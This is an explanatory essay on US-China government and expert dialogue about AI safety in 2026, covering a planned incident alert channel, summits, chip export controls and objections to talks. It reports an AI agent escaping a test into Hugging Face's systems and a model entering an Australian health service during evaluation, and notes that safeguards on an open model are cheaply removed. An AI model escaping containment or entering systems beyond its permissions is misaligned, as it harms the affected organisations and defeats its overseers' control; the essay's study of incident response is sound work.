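In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander feared the mismatch could happen again. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership group. They advised Washington to match the political standing of any such envoy and to bring technical experts from the relevant agencies as well. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they quote, thought a senior figure would help only if both countries also brought people who understood AI, cyber operations, intelligence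 and the laboratories.

### From Mythos to the White House

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

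Both governments had reason to worry. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI for large-scale attacks on American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Chinese banks and hospitals presumably rely on some of the same software as American ones, but nobody in China could use the model that was finding security flaws in it.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent described a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but five days after the summit the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

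The dialogue did not take place until 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it a first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

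China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI talks took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. This was practical because Bessent and He Lifeng already met often and had the authority to make agreements. But a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and trade negotiators are poorly suited to discussing how an agent escaped from a test.

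On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, Trump posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's position apparently differed, because at the White House that day he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

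Late on 25 September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That afternoon, Kelly and colleagues had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese version of the announcement listed AI seventh among eight results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

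The armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials might therefore use one channel for an accident with a military drone and another for a runaway commercial AI agent, and they would have to decide quickly which kind of accident had occurred.

Three days after the summit, a reporter asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

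### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no clear public sign that the AI Dialogue held a separate session in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account of their meeting, published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention separate talks between AI officials, nor do Bessent's reported remarks on American television the next day.

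On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. The caption is weak evidence that the date still held, since an editor may have copied it from the September announcement.

The governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange. Bessent had encouraged this interpretation on 10 November, when he announced in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. But a conversation between two presidents is poorly suited to comparing test methods, so the technical part of the exchange either happened privately or has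 not happened yet.

The outcome in Shenzhen was general. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

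Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI but was inconsistent about its scope. AsiaOne quoted him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a small drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an offensive. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for AI to always remain under human control, with no reference to military decisions. Given the Brookings and Tsinghua definitions, it is unclear what kind of human involvement the two leaders meant.

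None of these accounts adds anything about how the incident channel will operate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the channel would have to work

A warning is useful only if the right official receives it in time and can act on it. The governments would therefore have to settle at least six things in advance. Bessent's remarks cover part of the first two and touch on the fifth.

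| Element | What the governments must settle | What they had made public by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events require a warning | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Sender | Which office decides to warn, and how a company reaches it | Either government, about its own country's models |
| Recipient | Which office answers at any hour, and whom it must alert | Nothing |
| Content | What the first message must contain and what it may leave out | Nothing |
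| Deadline | How many hours may pass after discovery | Notice should be swift, with no number |
| Follow-up | Updates, questions, offers of help, and the response to a missed warning | Nothing |

The trigger for a notice is the hardest part to define. If the threshold is too low, the two governments will notify each other whenever an AI agent deletes the wrong file, and the duty officers will stop reading the notices. If it is too high, a government can decide that nearly any embarrassing event falls short. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries have no shared criteria for a warning and no common idea of how to respond to one. He fears that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

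Bessent's description also has a gap, because he spoke of each government reporting incidents with its own models. That works for a closed model on its developer's servers. But if criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital in Texas, the Chinese government might learn of it late, if at all. The American government would know about the attack but, under a strict reading, would have nothing to report because the model was not American.

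The government sending a warning depends on the company that developed the AI agent, because usually only that company can see that the agent has escaped from a test. The company's lawyers may prefer to investigate before they tell anyone. A government that learns of the escape from a newspaper can't give an early warning, even if it has a good channel to Beijing. Each country therefore needs a domestic reporting procedure that is faster than the international one.

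The recipient needs an office staffed at night by people who can read the other country's language and are allowed to wake a minister. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier have plenty of authority but probably not much technical knowledge. National computer-emergency teams have that knowledge but lack the authority, so the two governments could use both channels. The teams would exchange technical details while the senior officials made clear that nobody intended an attack. Communication would still depend on the other side answering, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023.

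The first message should contain what the other country needs to protect itself and avoid a wrong conclusion. It should include roughly when the incident began, what kind of system was involved, whether the system is still running, which addresses it used, and whether any government ordered its actions. The message should not describe the weakness that let the agent escape until it is fixed, because the recipient's hackers could use it. The message also need not reveal how capable the model is, although the other side will try to guess.

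The deadline forces a choice between speed and certainty, because an accurate account of a breach can take weeks, by which time it is useless as a warning. Under a sensible rule, the sender would give a short first notice within hours, state how confident they are in it, and correct it later. Officials will accept that rule only if they don't expect to be punished for a false alarm.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, argues that the planned incident channel can't remain a verbal promise. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It also argues that reporting is useful beyond emergencies, because it creates a record of cases that people need to learn how the risks develop.

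That reasoning is persuasive, but a government that faces a penalty for reporting late has a motive to decide that the event was never reportable. A confidential review of each case, with no penalty for an honest mistake, would probably produce a better record.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The incident channel did not exist when OpenAI's agent reportedly escaped from a test into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. If it had existed, four groups would have had to pass the news along, each with information the others lacked.

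Suppose Hugging Face's security staff notice the intruder first. They can see that something has entered their systems, but not whether it is a person or an AI, or who is responsible. At this point no official in Washington has a reason to call Beijing, because this could be one of many ordinary break-ins.

OpenAI's engineers then connect the intrusion with their own test. They now know that the attacker is an AI agent and that nobody at the company told it to attack Hugging Face. They may not know whether it has copied files, left something behind or reached other computers. The company should tell the American government at this point, but it will be tempted to wait until it has answers.

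The American officials have to decide whether the event concerns China. An American company's agent broke into Hugging Face, which is based in the United States, but Chinese developers publish models there and Chinese companies download them. If the agent had altered a popular file, the damage could reach thousands of computers in China within days. The officials cannot rule this out on the first day, which is a good reason to warn China.

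A useful first notice would therefore give the Chinese duty officer only the basic facts and a deadline for the next update. It would state that an AI agent had escaped from a test at an American company and entered a site that Chinese firms use, that no American agency had directed it, and that investigators did not yet know whether it had changed any files. Chinese officials could then ask companies to pause downloads and compare their files with older copies.

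The Chinese side might also doubt the message, since the US government would also claim that no American agency directed the operation if an intelligence service had carried it out. The channel can't remove that doubt, but later updates would include details the Chinese side could check. If the notice lists the addresses the agent used and Chinese engineers find traffic from those addresses where the Americans said it would be, the account becomes more believable.

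The notice might also have brought help. The Chinese model that reportedly helped contain the agent was open, so people could download it without asking anyone. In a future case the useful tool might be private, and asking for it would be the fastest way to get it.

Whether a rule would have required the notice depends on its wording:

- If the trigger is a serious incident involving a country's own model, the case almost certainly qualifies.
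- If it is loss of control, the case qualifies under the UN panel's definition for as long as nobody could count on stopping the agent.
- If it is damage inside the other country, there would be nothing to report until somebody in China found some.
- If it is a threat to national security, which is how Lim and Kok described the American proposal, officials could argue either way for days.

In the most dangerous variation, the agent enters a Chinese company's servers. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American computers before anyone in Washington knew about the test, and they might respond before OpenAI had finished its first meeting about the intrusion.

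This scenario is plausible because an OpenAI model has already entered a foreign government's system. The company disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, a model reached non-public parts of a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally and could assume the intrusion was an accident. Chinese officials would have less reason to assume that if a model entered one of their systems. A channel between only the United States and China would also not help Australia in a case like this one.

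### How much to ask of the talks

People who support official talks disagree about what they should aim for, and the proposals range from comparing notes to stopping development.

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal, a regular exchange of best practice between technical experts in government agencies. Neither government would have to make concessions. The experts would discuss a short list of problems: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. Red lines and limits on release might come later, once the two governments had rebuilt some trust.

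This could still change behaviour through "parallel" discussions and actions, an idea MacCarthy and Schonander adopt from Sheehan. Each government acts because it thinks a measure is in its own interest, whether or not the other does the same. If American officials learned that a cheap test had caught a dangerous model in Shanghai, they could introduce the test at home without signing anything. The agreement on military AI that Bessent described follows this approach. He insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", since each country has its own reasons to keep humans in command.

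Parallel action works less well when safety measures hurt developers commercially. Both governments might, for example, want developers to delay a powerful model by three months for testing. If only American companies delay, they lose customers and perhaps their lead. Each government may therefore refuse to go first, even though both want the delay. Sharing best practice will not solve this problem, because both sides already know how to test.

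Triolo proposes something in between. He thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. In July MacCarthy and Schonander judged that this went beyond what the next phase could achieve. That judgement is now partly out of date, because ten weeks later the governments agreed to create an incident channel, though they did not agree on red lines. The channel does not strictly need them. Governments should find a reporting threshold easier to accept than a red line, because it only requires them to make a phone call and does not forbid any action.

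Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, says one goal of the talks should be agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A Chinese negotiator would surely notice that he calls only the American constraints "modest". Such agreements would directly address the problem of the three-month delay, but each government would need to know whether the other was complying, and the technical means of checking are far from ready.

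Abiri's article suggests narrowing the next round to what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could handle this through parallel national rules or a mutual commitment. Bessent also expects the dialogue to cover tests before release.

The most far-reaching proposal is what some AI safety researchers call "Plan A", a treaty-like agreement to pause or greatly slow the most advanced development while scientists learn how to control it. Its supporters think the smaller proposals don't match the danger. They argue that if a system beyond human control could harm everyone, even well-run talks about testing only make the race slightly more orderly. But a pause would need the strictest verification of any proposal and would reward cheating the most. MacCarthy and Schonander reject even shared norms as a goal for the present dialogue, and Trump has made clear that he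 opposes tight controls.

The official talks are currently closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, with an emergency line added. That is probably the most the two governments could agree on in 2026. But supporters of constraints can fairly object that an exchange of best practice doesn't oblige either government to move on to harder subjects.

### The dispute over trading chips for safety

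The Chinese diplomats in Geneva wanted relief from export controls, which suggests a bargain in which the United States would allow China to buy better AI chips and China would accept stronger safety measures, such as tests before release or limits on open-weight models.

The argument for the bargain is that it gives each side something it wants. Meeting an American safety request would cost China money and perhaps slow its progress, so Chinese officials may reasonably ask for something in return. Chips are one of the few things the United States could offer that China cannot easily get elsewhere. If the United States demands restraint while tightening its chip controls, it looks as if it is using safety to keep a rival behind.

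Singer nevertheless thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and specifically oppose exchanging more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. McGuire wants tighter export controls but thinks they would not rule out cooperation on safety. All four treat protection against AI accidents as something China should want for itself.

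It is also hard to trade chips fairly for a promise to test models carefully, because the chips are useful as soon as they arrive and can't be taken back, while the promise is easy to weaken and hard to check. Offering chips for the promise could even encourage Chinese officials to hold back safety measures they would otherwise have introduced, in the hope of trading them later.

The size of the American offer is also uncertain. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne. If China does not want the chips it can already buy, an offer of slightly better ones might not be worth much. Alternatively, Chinese buyers may be holding out for the best chips, which Washington is least willing to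 sell.

Both governments should keep chip issues separate from safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the United States should not use the talks to limit how capable Chinese models become, which is the purpose of export controls. For the same reason, they advise against using the talks to press China to give up open-source models, which are the basis of Chinese companies' strategy at home and abroad.

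The separation between the AI talks and chip controls is fragile in practice. The negotiators in New York left chip controls out of the AI talks, but those talks were part of a trade negotiation in which chips are a central grievance. The Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Xi still called for coordination on AI risks that week, so the dispute did not stop the leaders from talking about safety, though it may have made detailed discussions harder for their officials.

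### What outside scientists could supply

Officials have agreed to create an incident channel before agreeing on what should go through it. Scientists who have spent years on definitions can help with that, and the people preparing the talks seem to know this. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a core participant in Track II dialogues and to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Those involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to work on specifics in November. The first task Yuyuan Tantian listed was to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control.

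The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already compared definitions of loss of control, so negotiators could begin with the known differences. From these, scientists could draft a trigger that a duty officer can apply without a philosophical debate. One possibility would be to require a notice when all three of these conditions hold:

- An AI system has acted without its operator's permission.
- It has entered a computer that the operator does not control.
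- The operator cannot show within a few hours that the other country's systems are safe.

The Hugging Face breach would have met the first two conditions and probably the third. An agent that misbehaves inside a sealed laboratory would not meet the second condition, and excluding such cases would greatly reduce the number of messages between the two governments. Misuse of a chatbot that is following instructions would not meet the first condition, so it would need a separate rule.

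Thresholds also need numbers, which scientists could help set by studying past incidents. They could remove the names of companies and countries from twenty incidents and ask American and Chinese experts separately which ones deserved a warning. If the two groups disagreed about half of them, the definition would need more work. The exercise would cost little and reveal no secrets.

Laboratories that use the same basic method to test whether a model can copy itself would understand each other's alerts more quickly. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that. The two sides could also rehearse a false alarm, a late warning and a message that the recipient does not believe. Track II groups have run similar exercises for years and could run them again with the officials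 who will staff the channel.

The dialogues can also help scientists from both countries get to know each other before an incident. If a Chinese duty officer receives a strange message about an escaped AI agent, a scientist in Beijing who has worked with the American investigators could judge whether it makes sense. That scientist cannot accept the warning on China's behalf or promise that China will not retaliate. The governments would have to decide beforehand whom their officers may call and what they may tell them. Engineers at the frontier developers should be at the top of the contact list.

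## The case against talking, and the replies

Some people oppose direct contact between American and Chinese engineers. American critics mostly argue that China takes more from such contacts than it gives. Chinese critics suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. Most critics on both sides write about official talks, and some of their points don't apply to scientists and retired officials, who can't make concessions for their governments.

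### What Beijing gains

McGuire makes the most detailed American case against talking in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and wrote the article just before the May 2026 summit. He argues that Beijing worries less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States. He puts the gap at eight months and says China thinks it can close it, so it would reject any limit that made this harder. He expects China to use the talks to ask for technology, as its diplomats had done in Geneva.

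McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire also points out that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came nine months before American and Soviet leaders signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements in 1963.

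Critics also say that China benefits from talks even when they produce no results. Kimmel summarises their reasoning that long negotiations postpone changes to the status quo, which often suits Beijing, and that taking part makes a government look responsible. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, partly confirms the second point in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He recalls that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the Biden administration's request to discuss AI safety, but agreed once it realised that the world expected the two powers to lead and that agreeing had little downside.

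The complaint about delay hardly applies to expert dialogues, because no government postpones a law to wait for them. The complaint about respectability does apply, since a Chinese institute that hosts Hinton and Bengio gains standing abroad whatever its government does. In return, the foreign scientists get Chinese signatures on a text about red lines, which they can show to officials in both countries.

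McGuire wants the United States to apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in its export controls and extending its lead to 18 or 24 months, until Beijing fears American models enough to accept restraints and keep to them. His own evidence about the strategists makes this doubtful, because people who think the Soviet Union suffered for conceding too much may become less willing to sign anything as their own position weakens. Kimmel observes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. McGuire does accept a narrow official dialogue, which he thinks could build relationships and lay the foundation for later negotiations. Supporters of the expert meetings hope for roughly the same.

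Other sceptics fear that harmless talks will turn into binding limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage until Japan pulled out in 1934, leaving the other navies with plans based on limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Because an AI programme that broke a treaty would look just like one that kept it, the institute advises talking without signing anything.

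That advice is compatible with most Track II work, but not with the compulsory audits IDAIS has asked for. Reliable verification would address the concerns raised by both historical cases, but the methods are not ready.

### Can Chinese experts speak freely?

An American who spends three days with a Chinese professor may learn only the government's position. Some Chinese participants take that position in public. Lu Chuanying, who has played in the Brookings-Tsinghua crisis games, told People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) that American lobby groups run smear campaigns against Chinese AI to promote "decoupling" and protect American firms' market share. Lu may well believe this, but readers can't tell from comments in a state newspaper.

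Former American officials reply that talking serves US security. Jeannette Chu worked to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands as the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, she called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". According to Chow, she argued that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether they really wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

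Chu's argument holds even if the Chinese participants are guarded, because a prepared answer still shows what a government wants others to believe. However, her last phrase gives them another reason to be guarded.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese contacts go beyond the official line. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in September 2025 he asked people involved in a new Chinese framework on AI safety why it dealt more fully with misuse and loss of control. They answered that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, some people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy told Sheehan that officials were treating it as just another cyber tool, while others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk. He could not say which reaction the leadership shared. Sheehan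 has followed Chinese AI policy for years, so a newcomer might have learned much less.

### Stolen designs and export controls

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, call cooperation with Beijing on AI "a fool's errand" in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024). Their main example is Westinghouse, an American company whose AP1000 reactor became the core of China's nuclear energy programme under a 2006 agreement. They write that over the next decade entities tied to the Chinese government stole designs and personal data from the company, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

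They predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology, sign agreements, break them and then demand more. The first step largely matched what happened in Geneva two months later, but the Americans refused to trade, so the later steps never followed.

Westinghouse worked with China on a reactor for years, but scientists at a dialogue don't develop a product together. Safety research can still leak useful knowledge, but the losses that now most worry US officials have other causes. McGuire lists chip smuggling and the copying of American models through distillation. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairs describe Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the models' answers, which cancelling expert dialogues would not stop.

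RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) answers the argument about leaks by suggesting that helping a rival become safer can also make the United States safer. It treats the American decision to help the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons as a precedent.

Another objection is that safety talks will weaken support for export controls. Burnham (2025), also of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, condemned a deal to let Chinese companies buy better Nvidia chips, calling it a concession and a bad precedent for negotiations. The deal came five months before the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, so those talks can hardly have caused it. Washington also tightened the controls again just before the Shenzhen summit, when the AI dialogue was already under way.

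Critics could answer that when officials quietly shelve restrictions to protect a summit, nobody outside government sees it. The suspicion is reasonable, since Xiao openly asks that no new sanctions be imposed just before a dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo describes how each side pledged in October 2025 to avoid steps the other saw as major escalations, including chip controls. But that pledge was part of a trade truce in which China could threaten to withhold rare earths, and AI safety gave Beijing no comparable leverage.

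Contact also need not involve a concession. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took part in unofficial meetings on loss of control over AI in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. These meetings had no authority to make concessions on chips. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, who is defending his own work, calls common cause on loss-of-control risks "a strategic choice" and warns that if Americans stay away, others will write the rules without them.

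### Three episodes from the official record

Sceptics often cite three failures of official diplomacy.

The first is a pledge the two governments made during Xi's state visit in 2015 not to "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026).

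Even that accusation would be hard to test against the pledge, because if a private Chinese company copied a model through false accounts, somebody would have to prove that the government knew about it and supported it. Governments should therefore make promises about events that both sides can observe rather than about motives.

Participants in expert dialogues make no promises on behalf of states, so they can't break one in this way. But they can repeat the drafting mistake, as IDAIS did by using the word "unduly" in its red lines.

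The second failure came in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In response, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks. It had also pulled back from dialogue after the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and the collision of an American EP-3 spy plane with a Chinese jet.

The climate talks are a difficult example for supporters of dialogue. China suspended them to punish the United States over an unrelated dispute, even though a warming climate harms both countries. An AI dialogue that is part of trade negotiations is at least as vulnerable to suspension.

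Unofficial talks have proved more durable than official ones. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams kept meeting while the official AI talks were frozen. But the Chinese government could probably stop such meetings without announcing it, because Chinese universities would be unlikely to send staff against its wishes. The dialogues have survived poor relations, but they have not yet faced a military crisis over Taiwan.

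In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. The technology was in place and the Americans knew whom to call, so the failure was political rather than technical.

This is the most worrying precedent for the planned incident channel, though it applies only partly to the experts. A scientist in Beijing can answer a colleague's message without military approval, and may do so when ministers refuse to speak. But if the government has decided on silence, answering takes courage, and the scientist might reasonably wait for permission. Personal contacts are more useful before that decision, in the first hours when officials are still trying to find out what happened.

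### "Safety" as a pretext

On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post accused the United States of turning the "safety boundaries" it had drawn for itself into default rules for the world. It demanded that all participants jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition".

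Anthropic is easy to criticize because it warns about dangerous AI and also wants to slow China down. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, the company published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), one of the paper's scenarios has the United States keeping a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominating the writing of AI rules. A Chinese official who read the paper on the day Trump and Xi discussed AI safety would have had good reason to ask whether Anthropic's main aim was safety or slowing China.

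Chinese critics also object to the June order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, write that the company could not check its users' nationality and took the models offline worldwide. They see the order as an outdated Cold War tactic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She supports cooperation on serious risks, but AI Safety in China quotes her as saying China would not be "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone.

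The suspicion is partly right, since McGuire says that safety talks should go together with measures to slow China's AI development. But safety is a poor explanation for American policy as a whole. Gewirtz recalls that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety until Mythos changed the mood, while the export controls stayed in place. The administration would be unlikely to have spent its first year mocking safety if it needed safety as an excuse. Washington usually defends the controls on grounds of military and economic rivalry, and Chinese critics can object to those grounds without assuming a hidden motive.

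Chinese views of the danger have changed too. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina that Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for keeping Chinese users out, but later began to fear that American companies would hold powerful hacking tools while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. This fear gives China its own reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

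The other Chinese complaint is that talks mean little while sanctions grow. Xiao, who wants the talks to succeed, criticizes both governments. She writes that Washington expands restrictions while asking for cooperation, and that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. Yuyuan Tantian had also said that before any "substantive" discussion the United States must prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Officials met in New York three weeks later, although the federal framework for American developers was still voluntary. The conditions set out in state media may therefore be negotiable.

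### Attackers who belong to neither side

Supporters of dialogue in the United States and China point to the danger that third parties pose to both countries. Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, published a version of this argument aimed at hawks, which says that a mutual threat "holds strong even when there is no trust". McGuire himself accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries.

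Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about whether Beijing feels this threat as strongly as Washington does. Sheehan offered ChinaTalk the "half-baked take" that China does not see itself as a target of foreign terrorists the way Americans do, which might explain its scepticism about AI-assisted weapons. Gewirtz objected that the Chinese leadership is obsessed with worst cases. Sheehan replied that the enemy in those worst cases is usually the United States. If Sheehan is right, a dialogue should start with ordinary crime, which hurts China even when no foreign plot is involved.

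The host, Jordan Schneider, described how that might happen. A Chinese laboratory would match Mythos in perhaps nine months. By then the rest of the world would have repaired its software, and China would have the most weaknesses left for ransomware gangs to exploit. A Chinese model matched Mythos sooner than he expected. The House chairs cite an American developer that found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos. Anyone can download the model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

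The chairs also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They present this as a reason to distrust Chinese AI. The attacks are equally good evidence that criminals can use a model against a country outside the rivalry, and criminals could use the same tool against Chinese banks.

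### Getting into the same room

People who accept all the arguments for talking may still decide not to go, for fear of being detained. Just after the May summit, China detained Min Zin, an American researcher on Southeast Asia, at an academic conference the Chinese government had invited him to. The State Department declared him wrongfully detained on 20 August, according to Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper. Min Zin does not work on AI, and nothing connects his case to the dialogues. But IDAIS has met twice in China, and an invitation from the hosts no longer seems to offer participants much protection.

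Chinese researchers who travel to the United States also face risks, besides the difficulty of getting visas. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they should not have to worry about losing future travel or exchanges for joining a technical discussion. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. A neutral venue lowers the risk of detention but doesn't protect participants from criticism at home.

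American law could make contact harder. Members of Congress have introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which People's Daily Online describes as an attempt to restrict cooperation with Chinese research institutions. Some Chinese companies, including Zhipu, are already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The export rules cover unpublished technical information as well as goods. They don't forbid discussing published research, but a cautious university lawyer may not want to rely on the distinction between published and unpublished information.

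Politics adds to the caution. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, released the House report on 20 November 2026. Over seven months they had demanded documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawmakers compared the models to Huawei equipment, which cost billions to remove from American networks.

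The recommendations cover building American alternatives, tracking Chinese models, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying and working with allies. None of these headings concerns scientific dialogue. But after seeing Congress question Airbnb over a customer-service chatbot, companies may not want their engineers on a panel with Chinese developers.

The case of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, shows how awkward dialogue has become. Its chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing, and the company made the open model that reportedly helped contain OpenAI's escaped agent. But the House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Anthropic is in a similar position in China. Its staff have joined both IDAIS and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but Chinese state media attack it by name. If an agent escaped from either company, that company's engineers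 might need help from the other's engineers within hours.

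## Whether the dialogues change national policy

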